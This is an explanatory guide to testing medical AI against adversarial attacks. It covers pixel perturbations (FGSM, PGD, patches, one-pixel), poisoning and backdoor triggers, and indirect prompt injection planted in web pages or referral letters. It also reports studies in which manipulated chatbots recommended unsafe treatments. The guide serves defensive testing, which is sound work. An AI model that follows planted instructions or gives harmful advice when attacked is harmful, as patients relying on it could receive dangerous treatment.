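# Adversarial attacks on medical AI that reads text, images and sound: how to test for them and defend against them

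## What an adversarial attack on a medical AI system is

An adversarial attack on a medical AI system is a deliberate change to the system's input, the surrounding material it works from, or the data it learned from, meant to make it give a wrong output. For example, Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial attacks on medical machine learning*, took a picture of a benign mole that a neural network classified correctly with more than 99% confidence, and added a faint pattern computed to mislead the network. The pattern changed each pixel by a tiny amount at most, and the mole looks the same to a person, but the network classified the altered picture as malignant with 100% confidence.

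Finlayson and colleagues put the probability of the pattern occurring by chance near zero, although it looks like static when printed on its own. The network was highly accurate on ordinary photographs, so a hospital that had checked only its accuracy would have had no warning of this weakness.

### How a classifier reaches an answer, and how an attacker changes it

A computer stores a photograph as a list of numbers. A colour image 224 pixels square, a common input size, holds about 150,000 of them, each recording the brightness of one pixel in red, green or blue. A neural network multiplies these numbers by other numbers, called weights, and adds up the results. It then passes the sums through more layers of the same kind and produces one score for each possible label. A last step converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one, such as 0.99 for benign and 0.01 for malignant.

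Training sets the weights. A program runs the network on images with known labels and computes the *loss*, a number that measures how wrong each answer is. Classifiers commonly use the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave to the correct label. If the network gives a benign mole a 0.99 probability of being benign, the loss is 0.01; if it gives 0.01, the loss is 4.6. The *gradient* is a list of slopes, one for each adjustable number. Each slope measures how fast the loss rises or falls when that number alone goes up a little. During training, the adjustable numbers are the weights. The program moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this many times.

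An attacker can use the same gradient method to increase the loss instead of reducing it. Mądry, Belyaeva and colleagues (2018) compare the two problems in their MIT lecture notes, *Adversarial Examples and Misclassification Attacks*. Training adjusts the weights θ to make loss(θ, x, y) small, where x is the input and y its correct label. The attacker keeps θ fixed and looks for a change δ to the input that makes loss(θ, x + δ, y) large. The gradient now contains one slope per pixel value, and the attacker raises the values with positive slopes and lowers those with negative slopes. Ordinary training software computes all 150,000 slopes in one pass, so the attacker does not have to guess which changes increase the loss most.

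The change δ is called the *perturbation*. Its size must be limited, because otherwise the attacker could substitute a different image. In *Survey on Adversarial Attack and Defense for Medical Image Analysis*, Dong, Chen and colleagues (2024) define an adversarial example as an input x + δ that the model labels wrongly and whose distance from x is at most a bound ε. They mostly measure distance by the largest change to any single pixel value.

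Such small changes can matter so much partly because their effects add up across many inputs. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) shows this for a simple model that multiplies each input by a weight and adds the results to get a score. If an attacker shifts each of n inputs by ε, always in the direction that pushes the score the desired way, the score moves by ε × m × n, where m is the average size of a weight. A larger image has more inputs, so the score can move further even though the limit on each pixel's change stays the same. With 150,000 inputs, weights of size 0.01 and shifts of 0.01 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, the score moves by 15, while a lead of 4.6 between two labels already amounts to 99% confidence. Random shifts of the same size mostly cancel, because they push the score up about as often as down, and would typically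 move it by only about 0.04 in this example.

Real networks are not simple sums, but Goodfellow and colleagues argue that they come close enough to be vulnerable in the same way, because designers prefer nearly linear components, which are easier to train. As evidence, they show that a fast one-step attack based on this linear view fooled a wide variety of networks. Other researchers have since traced the weakness to the data. Networks learn some patterns that predict the label but are fragile, and an attacker can disturb these without changing anything a person would look at. Probably the most useful point for a tester comes from Mądry and colleagues, who note that standard training minimises the average loss on natural examples. It does not account for an attacker, so high accuracy on a normal test set is no evidence that a network resists attack.

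### Text, images and sound

*Securing AI-based Healthcare Systems using Blockchain Technology* (Shinde, Patil and colleagues, 2022) sorts medical AI by type of input. Some systems read clinical notes, laboratory reports and, more recently, chats with patients. They can be used to identify critically ill patients from their records. Others analyse scans and photographs, for example to check the retina for diabetic eye disease. A third group analyses sound, for example by classifying recorded coughs to help diagnose respiratory disease. This group also includes speech software, which can transcribe a consultation and draft the note.

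An attacker can change images and sound in very small steps. An ordinary digital image stores each value at one of 256 levels, and nobody notices a shift of one level. Goodfellow and colleagues changed a well-known network's classification of a photograph by shifting its values by about that much. Sound can be altered in much the same way. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the attack taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes an experiment in which Carlini and Wagner made a speech recogniser transcribe a waveform very similar to the original as any text they chose.

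Text can only be changed in discrete steps, since no word lies a hundredth of the way from "benign" to "malignant". An attacker can swap, misspell, add or delete a word, and every such change is visible on the page. The gradient may still show which words most affect the output, but the attacker then has to search through possible replacements. The altered note must also still mean the same to a reader, and this requirement replaces the limit on the size of the change. Finlayson and colleagues illustrate this with a hypothetical program that rates the risk of opioid abuse. It gives a high rating to a note mentioning "back pain" and "alcohol abuse", but a low rating when those terms are replaced with "lumbago" and "alcohol dependence". A doctor would read the two notes as nearly equivalent, and neither contains a false statement.

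Some attacks visibly change the image. For example, rotating a photograph to a particular angle can be enough to change its classification. Finlayson and colleagues point out that a dermatologist could in theory hold the camera at any angle, so this manipulation is hard to call fraud.

### The terms that testers use

The altered mole photograph is an *evasion attack*, in which the attacker changes the input to a finished model but not the model itself. In *poisoning*, the attacker corrupts the data a model learns from, for example by relabelling some of the scans. A *backdoor* is a behaviour planted by poisoning that appears only when the input contains a trigger the attacker chose. Vassilev and colleagues give a small square of white pixels as a typical trigger. A chest X-ray model with that backdoor could perform normally on every film in a validation set and still return the attacker's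 answer for any film containing the square. The attacker has to reach the system twice, first to plant the behaviour and then to place the trigger.

*Prompt injection* is an attack on language models, the programs behind chatbots. A language model receives the developer's instructions, the user's question and any supporting documents as a single input. The attacker adds instructions to that input for the model to follow. The injection is *indirect* when these instructions come from a document, image or web page rather than from the user, for example in a hidden line in a referral letter.

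Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows. A *white-box* attacker knows the model's internals, including its weights, and can compute the gradient exactly. A *black-box* attacker sees only the model's answers. Vassilev and colleagues regard black-box attacks as more practical, and say the main reason to study white-box attacks is to understand the worst case. A black-box attacker can still find a working perturbation by sending inputs and watching the answers, typically with fewer than 1,000 queries. Testers record their assumptions about the attacker in a *threat model*, a statement of who the attacker is, what they can access and change, and what they want.

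The other black-box route is for attackers to build an attack on their own model and then use it against the target. An attack built on one model is said to *transfer* if it also works on another. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, measured transfer among six small models that read handwritten digits. They altered images until one model got all of them wrong, then gave the same images to the other five. Those models' error rates ranged from 2% to 87%, depending on the pair. Transfer is therefore possible but unreliable, and one failed attempt against a hospital's model shows little about whether the next will succeed.

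*Robust accuracy* is a model's accuracy on inputs that someone has attacked in a stated way. *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems* (Finlayson, Chung and colleagues, 2018) reports a skin-image classifier with 87.6% accuracy on clean photographs, 37.9% under an attack transferred from another model, and 0% under a white-box attack. Because robust accuracy depends on the attack, a figure is hard to interpret unless the attack is reported with it.

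The *attack success rate* is the share of attempts in which the attacker gets the intended output, and it depends on what each study counts. In the transfer experiment just mentioned, 62.1% of all the attacked photographs ended up with a wrong label. Counting only photographs that the model had classified correctly beforehand lowers the rate to about 57%, assuming that the attack corrected none of the model's own mistakes. With chatbots, someone must also judge whether an answer counts as the output the attacker wanted. *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice* (2025) tested whether three commercial models could be made to recommend unsafe or contraindicated treatments. The attacks succeeded in 102 of 108 trials, or 94.4%. They succeeded in all 36 trials on each of two models and in 30 of 36 on the third.

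### Noise, bias and ordinary error

Medical AI also fails without an attacker, and tests for those failures cannot replace tests for attacks. For example, the grain in a low-dose CT scan is noise from the physics of the scanner, which nobody designed to cause errors. Szegedy and colleagues compared computed perturbations with random noise on images of digits. Computed perturbations with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced accuracy to 0%. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1, about sixteen times stronger, made the digits hardly readable to people, but 51% of the classifications were still correct.

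Training a model on noisy images does little to protect it from adversarial attacks. When Goodfellow and colleagues trained a digit-recognition network on images with random noise added, their attack still caused errors on 86% to 90% of the test images, about the same as the 89% for a network without that training. A vendor's evidence that a product tolerates noisy scans is useful, but it does not show that the product can resist an attack.

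Bias is a systematic difference in how well a model serves different groups. *Key challenges for delivering clinical impact with artificial intelligence* (Kelly, Karthikesalingam and colleagues, 2019) cites mole classifiers that match dermatologists overall but do worse on darker skin because their developers trained them mostly on pictures of fair-skinned patients. Unlike an adversarial attack, this bias involves no manipulation, and the remedy is better data and testing by subgroup.

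The remaining failures are errors that nobody provoked. In another case that Kelly and colleagues describe, a skin classifier was more likely to call a lesion malignant if the photograph had a ruler in it, since doctors tend to measure the lesions that worry them. A pneumonia detector likewise learned to associate the disease with portable X-ray machines. Attacks differ from these errors in being intentional, but the same weakness can lead to both. A clinic that habitually leaves rulers in its photographs will produce errors, while someone who places a ruler beside a mole to get a malignant reading is carrying out an attack. This kind of attack doesn't require calculating a gradient.

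Attacks that extract patient data from a model are a different problem, a breach of confidentiality and not a wrong output.

### A short history

Adversarial attacks are older than deep learning. Vassilev and colleagues trace early forms to theoretical work in 1988 and to 2004 studies of how spammers got past e-mail filters. In 2013 Szegedy and colleagues showed that imperceptible changes could make deep networks misclassify images, and coined the term "adversarial examples". A group led by Biggio independently found a similar method that year. In April 2018 Finlayson and colleagues successfully attacked classifiers for retinal photographs, chest X-rays and skin images. That same month, the US Food and Drug Administration announced its approval of the first image-reading program that could make a diagnosis without a clinician. Finlayson and colleagues' 2019 article in *Science* brought the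 attacks to a wider medical readership, but noted that nobody had yet found a sophisticated attack of this kind in actual health care. *Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Based Medical Image Analysis Systems* (Ma, Niu and colleagues, 2019) reported that medical image models can be more vulnerable than models for everyday photographs, but that the attacks of the time were easy to detect.

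After 2023, much of the attention moved to language models, which attackers can often manipulate with plain sentences. *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models* (2025) describes experiments on three OpenAI models with 1,200 patient notes. The researchers altered either the models' hidden instructions or the data used for further training, to discourage COVID-19 vaccination, increase ibuprofen prescriptions and add unnecessary scans. Altering training data, known as poisoning, was by then a research topic of its own, and *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures* (2026) draws on 41 core studies of AI security and medical AI. The most recent work combines these lines of research by attacking vision-language models, which take images and text together and answer in text. *When Background Matters* (2026)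 reports misdirected diagnoses from six of these models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on images ranging from skin photographs and mammograms to CT, MRI and ultrasound.

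## Deciding which attacks to test for

Testers cannot try every attack on every input, and a good choice of which to try starts from a written threat model. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) argued that most research on defences had skipped this step. The papers they criticised limited the attacker to small changes to a given image, without naming any real attacker who would have to respect that limit. Someone who submits photographs of their own patients to an insurer, for example, does not have to keep the changes small.

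### Writing a threat model

A threat model for a clinical system should state who gains from a wrong output, what that person can access, what they can change, and who would notice.

Which errors a test should count depends on what the attacker wants. A clinic that earns money by removing moles gains when a classifier calls a benign mole malignant, but not when it calls a malignant mole benign. A test that combines both errors into one attack success rate could hide a weakness to the profitable one. Gilmer and colleagues call an attack *targeted* if the attacker needs one particular wrong label, and *untargeted* if any error will do. An untargeted attack might be enough for an extortionist who wants to show that a hospital's software is unreliable.

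The attacker's reach covers both knowledge and access. The tester writes down whether the attacker could obtain the model's weights, how many queries they could send, and whether they would alter the input before or after it enters the hospital's network. Bortsova, González-Gonzalo and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Attack Vulnerability of Medical Image Analysis Systems*, regard the black-box case as the most realistic for medical imaging. In their version, the attacker cannot query the hospital's model, so they develop the attack on a substitute model and rely on it also working on the hospital's.

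What an attacker can change depends largely on whether anyone else will see the original. Gilmer and colleagues describe a range of limits. Under the strictest, the attacker is given an image they did not choose and must return one that nobody could tell apart from it. Under a looser limit, the change may be obvious as long as the content survives. Under a still looser one, the attacker can submit anything that looks like a genuine input. An attacking clinic that photographs its own patients' moles falls under this last limit, since nobody else has seen the moles. A fair test of what it could do would include rotation, cropping, odd lighting and repeated retakes as well as computed pixel noise.

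Gilmer and colleagues point out that a defender has a large advantage if the attacker must commit to a method first, because the defender can then train on examples of it. Hospitals usually have to commit first, and they can be slow to replace their systems. Finlayson and colleagues note that in 2013 most hospitals still coded diagnoses with a system published in 1978, although its successor had existed since 1990. If a model stays in service that long, an attacker may have years to study it.

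Finally, the tester lists every person and every automatic check between the output and the patient. A radiologist who also reads the film might catch a false "normal", but a patient alone with a chatbot has no one to catch its errors. When researchers manipulated language models in *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models*, the models recommended ibuprofen for some patients with kidney disease. The study warns that such models can write plausible justifications for wrong conclusions, which makes the errors hard for non-experts to spot.

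These answers go into a rough estimate of risk. In *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2023) define risk as the probability of an attack times its cost, and use this to assess when a model hardened against attack is worth using. Hardening usually lowers accuracy on ordinary inputs. Let A be the ordinary model's accuracy on those inputs and p the share of all inputs that are attacks. Suppose every attack beats the ordinary model, the hardened model is as accurate on attacks as on ordinary inputs, and all errors are equally harmful. The two models then perform equally well overall if hardening lowers accuracy on ordinary inputs by A × p. If the ordinary model is 95% accurate and 1% of inputs are attacks, the hardened model must be more than 94.05% accurate to be the better choice.

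The result is very sensitive to the values in the equation. If an error caused by an attacker does ten times as much harm as an ordinary one, accuracy can fall to about 86% under the same equation. If only one input in 10,000 is an attack and both kinds of error are equally harmful, the hardened model's accuracy can fall by less than a hundredth of a percentage point. Nobody appears to know p for any medical system. Raff and colleagues recommend checking a random sample of outputs against careful expert labels, which at least gives an upper bound on p. A sample of 3,000 outputs with no sign of manipulation would suggest, with about 95% confidence, that p is below 0.1%, provided the experts could recognise a manipulated case.

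### Who gains from a wrong answer

The best-known argument that medicine will attract attackers is financial. Finlayson and colleagues put US medical fraud at about $250 billion a year and describe a long contest between providers, who want to be paid more, and insurers, who want to pay less. Some providers already bill for a more expensive service than they performed, known as *upcoding*. Insurers use software to catch them, so providers have a reason to learn what gets past it.

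Their dermatology scenario starts from the real case of a Florida dermatologist who was sentenced to 22 years in prison after performing more than 3,000 unnecessary operations. An insurer could respond by running every mole photograph through a classifier before paying for surgery. A dishonest clinic might first send in pictures of other patients' moles. If the insurer then checked that each picture came from the right patient, the clinic would next add adversarial noise to the right patient's picture.

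Insurers and drug companies could also profit from altering images. If a government rule required insurers to cover eye surgery whenever a program confirmed diabetic eye disease, an insurer could pay for fewer operations by altering mildly positive photographs so that the program read them as negative. In a drug trial, a company could alter the scans taken after treatment so that a program measured smaller tumours. Finlayson and colleagues cite a median revenue of $1.67 billion for a cancer drug within four years of approval, so even a small change in the results of a borderline trial could be worth a great deal.

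A threat model that lists only criminals would leave out any attackers who mean well. Finlayson and colleagues imagine a doctor who is sure that a patient needs an opioid but expects the insurer's risk program to refuse it, so the doctor types phrases known to produce an approval.

Attackers can also have motives that have little to do with billing. In *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology*, Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues (2025) name cybercriminals, blackmailers, malicious insiders and political actors engaged in cyber warfare as possible attackers. Drug companies and interest groups could also gain by steering the advice of chatbots and other language models towards a product or away from a vaccine.

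All of this shows motive, but the financial scenarios work only where a program's reading of an image or a note determines whether a payment is made. Finlayson and colleagues expected insurers to start demanding such readings. A tester should find out whether the system is used that way before giving these scenarios much weight.

### Features of medicine that invite attack

Finlayson and colleagues also argue that medicine is technically easier to attack than other fields, partly because the right answer is often in dispute. Specialists disagree about borderline moles and faint shadows, so if an attacker alters only borderline cases, an expert reviewer can't firmly call any of the results wrong. These are also the cases where a program's output is most useful.

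Medical images are also standardised, which helps both attackers and defenders. A technician positions the patient and sets the exposure by a fixed protocol, so an attack has to survive less variation than one on a self-driving car, where angle, distance and light all change. Finlayson and colleagues suggest that standardised capture could also make it easier to design defences specific to medicine.

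The third feature is similar model designs. Most successful medical image classifiers started from one of a few networks already trained on ImageNet, a large public collection of everyday photographs. Developers often publish which network they used, so an attacker can start from the same one. Bortsova and colleagues tested this on retinal photographs, chest X-rays and slides of lymph-node tissue, and found that shared pre-training can dramatically increase transfer, while differences in the medical data used for development considerably reduce it. A product trained on private hospital data is therefore a harder target than one trained on a public dataset, and a test that gives the attacker the developer's own data will overstate the danger from outsiders.

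### Where an attacker can get in

The entry points differ mainly in whether the attacker has to break into anything.

Many images arrive from outside the hospital. Clusmann and colleagues describe scans that an external radiologist makes and sends on an unprotected CD or DVD, or through a server whose protection varies. Anyone who handles the file on the way could alter it before the hospital's own security applies. An attacker can also act before the file exists. Finlayson and colleagues raise the possibility that an ophthalmologist could stick a computed pattern on the camera lens. Every photograph would then contain the attack from the start, so a digital fingerprint recorded at capture, which reveals only later tampering, would not detect it.

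Hospital image archives are often poorly protected. Bortsova and colleagues cite a 2020 investigation that found more than 45 million medical images on over 2,000 unprotected servers in 67 countries, where anyone could access them without hacking tools. The figure is old, and someone who can download an image can't necessarily replace it, but downloaded images would still help an attacker train a substitute model.

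Hospitals that use large commercial models usually send patient data to an outside provider, so attackers could also target the provider's systems or the connection to them. According to Clusmann and colleagues, a malicious browser extension would be enough to change a prompt that a clinician submits through a web page.

An attacker can get text to a medical AI without breaking into any system. Patients write portal messages and fill in forms, other clinics send referral letters, and a chatbot with a search function reads pages that strangers wrote. If a language model processes this text, anyone who wrote some of it can try prompt injection.

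Sound is also open to tampering. A patient who records a cough on a phone controls the room, the microphone and the file. An AI scribe's microphone picks up everyone present and any device playing audio nearby. Gilmer and colleagues considered a related attack on home voice assistants, with commands hidden in a voicemail or a television advertisement. They noted that the attack matters only if the assistant acts without confirming the command aloud. For a scribe, the equivalent check is a clinician reading the draft note.

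Software agents carry out tasks in other programs, so they can act on a wrong answer. Bettelheim (2026), in *Health care's emerging risk*, reports a survey of 250 health security and AI officials for Imprivata, a security company. It found that 28% of organisations had agents in regular use and another 44% were piloting or testing them, while 72% of respondents said staff were deploying AI tools without formal IT approval. Imprivata sells products for this problem, which is a reason for some caution about the numbers. Unapproved tools still make testing harder, because testers cannot write a threat model for software they do not know about.

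### Why not just change the report?

The main objection to all this is that an attacker would have easier options. Someone who can alter a scan inside a hospital's network can probably alter the radiology report too. Changing "benign" to "malignant" in the report takes no knowledge of machine learning and works whichever model the hospital uses. Raff and colleagues make this argument against the cancer scenario of Finlayson and colleagues. They add that criminals who attack hospitals mostly use ransomware, which locks files until the hospital pays, because adversarial attacks take more effort and bring in less money. Ordinary billing fraud is also easier than an adversarial attack, since it only requires entering a false code.

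Gilmer and colleagues argue that if an attacker can reach the goal without causing a labelling error, a test based on labelling errors may miss the real security problem. Experience in other fields supports this. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), on software that detects network intrusions, cites a finding by Apruzzese and colleagues that there is no concrete evidence of a real attacker ever using gradients to evade such software. Realistic attacks are also less reliable than laboratory ones. Raff and colleagues cite experiments in which attackers with imperfect knowledge succeeded at most 33% of the time, compared with 100% for those with full knowledge.

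Defenders of the research have several replies of varying strength. One is that some decisions involve no human-written report that an attacker could change. If an insurer's program reads the photograph and approves the payment, a clinic trying to cheat has to influence the program. This reply is sound wherever such automation exists, but it doesn't apply when a doctor reads every image and signs the result.

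A better reply is that some outsiders control only the input. A patient who writes to a chatbot, a clinic that sends in a photograph and a stranger who edits a web page cannot open the hospital's records, so they can't take the easier route. This reply is strongest for language models, because the attacker needs only ordinary sentences.

The choice of which attacks to test for also depends on how easily a fraudster could deny them. Bortsova and colleagues suggest that adversarial noise could be harder to detect than a falsified diagnostic code. Substituting another person's scan is easier to catch, because retinas and chest X-rays are nearly as distinctive as fingerprints. *Jekyll* (2021), a study of attacks that paint a disease into a patient's own scan, notes that a doctor or an identity check could flag such a substitution. But once an investigator compares a file containing adversarial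 noise with the original, the noise has no innocent explanation. A rotated photograph or a true synonym does have one, so a cautious fraudster would probably prefer those.

The argument from scale is weaker. Scale favours adversarial attacks only when a single change to the input reaches many decisions, because a billing department can also falsify thousands of codes with a short script. One lens pattern, for example, can affect every photograph a camera takes, and one planted web page can reach every user of a chatbot.

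On balance, the objection holds for an intruder who breaks into an image archive to add invisible noise, the scenario that much of the imaging literature assumes, but not for people who legitimately supply the input. It may also weaken over time. Raff and colleagues, who argue it most strongly, expect adversarial attacks to eventually become attackers' easiest option if an organisation improves only its ordinary security.

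### Attacks in real use

As of late 2026, there seems to be no publicly confirmed case of someone causing harm by attacking a medical AI system in clinical use with computed noise or planted instructions. In 2023, Raff and colleagues wrote that health institutions did not yet seem to suffer from such attacks. They examined eight alleged real-world cases, mostly from a public catalogue, and none was medical. In the clearest crime among them, thieves defrauded a Chinese government tax office, using stolen photographs and deepfakes to pass a face-recognition check, and obtained $77 million.

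Counts of incidents can include attacks that were only simulated. The OECD's *Medical AI Chatbots Vulnerable to Prompt Injection Attacks, Risking Harmful Advice*, an entry in a public monitor of AI incidents, covers the South Korean experiment in which planted instructions made commercial chatbots recommend dangerous treatments. It classifies the experiment as an "AI Incident" on the grounds that the harm was demonstrated, although the researchers ran simulations and no patient received the advice. An AI system wrote the classification, and the page carries a notice that it does not represent the OECD's official views.

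Some real events also fall outside the definition of an attack. Bettelheim describes a 2024 case in Ontario in which an automated note-taker joined a hospital meeting through an old calendar invitation, transcribed a discussion of seven patients and e-mailed a summary to 65 people. This was a serious privacy breach, but nobody had manipulated the software.

Raff and colleagues offer useful questions for sorting such reports. Did the event happen outside a research setting, and did someone intend harm? Would the attack have served a realistic attacker's goal, and was there an easier way to achieve that goal? Did the researchers attack a complete system, or only a model on a curated dataset?

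The closest thing medicine has to a routine attack is the gaming of billing software. Finlayson and colleagues cite the website of the Endocrine Society, a professional body, which advised against billing for metabolic syndrome in patients with obesity because insurers were likely to reject the combination. It recommended listing the component diseases instead. Each code is accurate, but the choice of codes can change whether the claim is accepted. Billing staff can find such combinations by trial and error, without any machine learning.

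The lack of confirmed attacks is decent evidence that crude attacks are uncommon. It is weaker evidence against careful attacks on borderline cases, because a hospital would have trouble telling those attacks apart from ordinary errors.

### What regulators require

In the United States, a 2022 law made cybersecurity a requirement for new medical devices that contain software and can connect to the internet. Since March 2023, manufacturers have had to submit a plan for handling vulnerabilities and a list of the device's software components. The June 2025 version of the FDA's device cybersecurity guidance recommends threat modelling and several kinds of testing, including penetration testing, in which hired experts try to break in. The guidance covers the whole device and does not require a specific level of robust accuracy.

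In its January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled devices, the FDA dealt with AI more specifically, listing data poisoning and model evasion among the threats a manufacturer should consider. FDA guidance contains recommendations, not binding rules. A manufacturer should check for a later version before relying on a draft.

Article 15 of the EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires high-risk systems to resist attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, providers must take measures to prevent, detect and respond to poisoning and inputs designed to cause mistakes. A test plan based only on the phrase "unauthorised third parties" could miss attacks by authorised users, such as the dishonest dermatologist.

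These duties do not yet apply to medical devices. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI and published on 24 July, amended the Act and postponed the dates. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, gives the new ones:

- 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include emergency patient triage
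- 2 August 2028 for AI in products already regulated under other EU laws, listed in Annex I, which include medical devices

Device makers had hoped to avoid the second date. Their trade body wanted the high-risk requirements applied through existing device law, but the May 2026 agreement did not grant this, MedTech Europe's *AI Act deal lands* (2026) reports. A note from the law firm Taylor Wessing, *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk*, calls the question settled.

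The AI Act's treatment of medical devices may change. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed a separate reform of device law that would move medical devices from Section A of the Act's Annex I to Section B, as *A Single Regulatory Framework for AI‑Enabled Medical Devices* (St John Lynch, Loughran and colleagues, 2026) explains. Most of the Act's high-risk rules do not apply directly to Section B products. The European Parliament's public health committee largely kept the Commission's overall proposal, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*. In September 2026 Germany's association of technical inspection bodies warned in *EU-Beratungen zu MDR/IVDR* that the reform could still take medical devices out of the AI Act.

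Manufacturers also lack an agreed way to show that they comply. The EU presumes that a system meets the Act if it follows official harmonised standards, but European Parliament Research counts only one such standard for high-risk systems by October 2026, covering quality management. The others are still in development. For now, a hospital that wants to know how well a product resists attacks has to ask the vendor which ones it tried.

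### Threat models for three systems

The table applies the four questions to a retinal screening tool, a patient chatbot and an AI scribe. The chatbot can search the web and read uploaded documents, and the scribe drafts notes but cannot place orders. Plausibility and harm are judgements relative to the other rows, because no one has measured how often these attacks occur. The rows run from highest to lowest priority.

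| System and attacker | What they reach and change | Who might notice | Plausibility | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot: an outsider promoting a product or a false claim | Plants instructions in a web page or document that the chatbot reads | Often only the patient | High | High: unsafe treatment, possibly for many users |
| Scribe: a patient or companion seeking a drug or a diagnosis | Speaks or plays words meant to steer the note | The clinician, if they read the draft closely | Medium | Medium to high: later clinicians may rely on the note |
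| Retinal tool: a clinic that earns money from positive results | Controls the camera and the submitted photograph | An insurer's auditor | Medium if the result triggers payment, otherwise low | Medium: needless treatment and cost |
| Retinal tool: an insurer that wants fewer operations | Alters stored images of mild disease | The treating doctor, who can examine the eye again | Low | High: delayed treatment and loss of sight |
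| Retinal tool: an intruder in the image archive | Adds invisible noise to stored photographs | Hospital IT staff, or a doctor who re-reads the image | Low | High: missed disease in many patients |
| Scribe: a clinician who wants to bill for more | Manipulates the recording so that the note supports a higher charge | An auditor with access to the audio | Very low | Low to medium: mostly financial |

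The last row illustrates the objection. A clinician who wants a false note can edit the draft, so a tester has little reason to spend time on disguised audio from that person. The same technique is worth testing when the attacker is a patient, who cannot edit the draft.

Given the clinic's access, it makes sense to test the retinal tool against lens patterns, rotations and selective retakes, as well as noise transferred from another model. The tool's design also affects how well an attack works. *Deceptive Tricks in Artificial Intelligence* (Zbrzezny and Grzybowski, 2023) describes an experiment in which Shah and colleagues built adversarial retinal images on one network and gave them to two other systems. Accuracy fell by 45% for a second neural network but by only 0.6% for a system that looks for individual lesions before deciding. A tester should therefore attack the whole product, not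 just the network inside it.

The ranking holds only for the deployment described. If a doctor reads every retinal photograph, the clinic and the archive intruder matter less. If a hospital lets the scribe place orders, the patient's spoken words could move to the top of the table, because an order may take effect before anyone reads the note.

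## Testing image classifiers against small pixel changes

A pixel-level test measures how often a classifier gives a wrong answer when an attacker may shift every pixel value by up to a limit, ε. It does not cover rotated images or selective retakes, which a dishonest clinic could also use. It is still a sensible place to start, because the attack software is free and the result provides a worst case for comparison with other attacks.

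### One step along the gradient

The simplest attack is the one-step method of Goodfellow and colleagues, known as the *fast gradient sign method* (FGSM):

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇L)

Here x is the list of pixel values, and ∇L is the gradient of the loss for the correct label. The program runs the image through the network, computes the gradient, and replaces each entry with its sign, +1 or −1. It then multiplies the signs by ε, adds them to the image, and clips any value outside the allowed brightness range.

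The method does not use the steepness of each slope because the limit applies to every pixel separately. Moving a pixel with a shallow slope still raises the loss a little, so the attacker gains nothing by moving it less than the full ε.

A linear classifier shows the effect exactly, because its weights determine which way to change each pixel. Suppose it takes a colour image 224 pixels square, which has 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 values. It multiplies each value by a weight of either 0.001 or −0.001 and adds the results to get a score s. The probability of disease is 1/(1 + e^−s), so a score of 2.20 means 90%.

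An attacker who wants a "healthy" answer lowers every value that has a positive weight and raises every value that has a negative one. With ε = 4/255, or four grey levels in an ordinary image, each change lowers the score by about 0.0000157 (0.001 × 4/255). The 150,528 changes together lower it by 2.36. The score falls to −0.16 and the probability to about 46%, so a classifier with a 50% threshold changes its answer.

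If the signs are random, the typical total is only 0.0000157 times the square root of 150,528, or about 0.006. That lowers the probability from 90% to 89.9%.

### Many small steps

In a real network the slopes change as the image changes, so a pixel that should go up at first may need to come down later. *Projected gradient descent* (PGD) deals with this by taking small steps and recomputing the slopes after each one:

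x_(t+1) = Π(x_t + α · sign(∇L(x_t)))

The step size is α. If a value has moved more than ε from the original, the projection Π moves it back to that limit.

Suppose a pixel has grey level 120, ε is four levels and α is one. The attack first moves the pixel to a random level between 116 and 124, say 122. If its slope is positive for the next three steps, the pixel goes to 123, 124 and then 125, and the projection returns it to 124. If the slope then turns negative, the pixel drops to 123. The program does this for all the pixel values at once, usually for 10 to 40 steps.

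The random start matters because the loss can have several peaks within the limit, and a single run may reach only a low one. Testers therefore repeat the attack from new random starts, called *restarts*, and count an image as broken if any run succeeds.

The extra steps can greatly change a test's result. Ma and colleagues attacked a skin-image classifier with pixel changes of at most 1/255. Its accuracy was 30.0% under FGSM and 0.4% under PGD with 20 steps. A tester who used only FGSM would have overestimated the classifier's resistance.

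### Other ways to search for a change

The Carlini-Wagner attack replaces the usual loss with the correct label's raw score minus the highest raw score among the other labels. The attacker lowers this difference until another label is ahead by a chosen margin. This helps when a network is almost 100% confident, because the usual loss is then so flat that a computer may round its gradients to zero. The version described in Liu (2025), *Adversarial Attacks on Reinforcement Learning-based Medical Questionnaire Systems*, has no fixed ε and looks for the smallest change that works. Liu also describes AutoAttack, a standard package of four attacks that needs little tuning. It combines two versions of PGD, a search for minimal changes and the query-based Square attack.

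Some attacks are less precise but easier to carry out. A *universal perturbation* is one fixed pattern that an attacker computes over many images and can add to new ones. A *patch* is a small area of the image that the attacker may change by any amount. A patch is visible, but someone can print it and put it in front of the camera.

A one-pixel attack limits the number of pixels changed, not how much each one changes. The usual method is differential evolution, which doesn't need the model's gradients. It starts with many candidate pixel positions and colours, combines them into new candidates, and keeps those that mislead the classifier most. Morshed, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *A Comprehensive Review of One-Pixel Attack*, reviewed 32 studies and found overuse of toy benchmarks, little variety in datasets and inconsistent metrics. They also note that classifiers are more vulnerable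 at low resolution, where each pixel carries more of the content. This attack is therefore probably a low priority for full-size clinical images.

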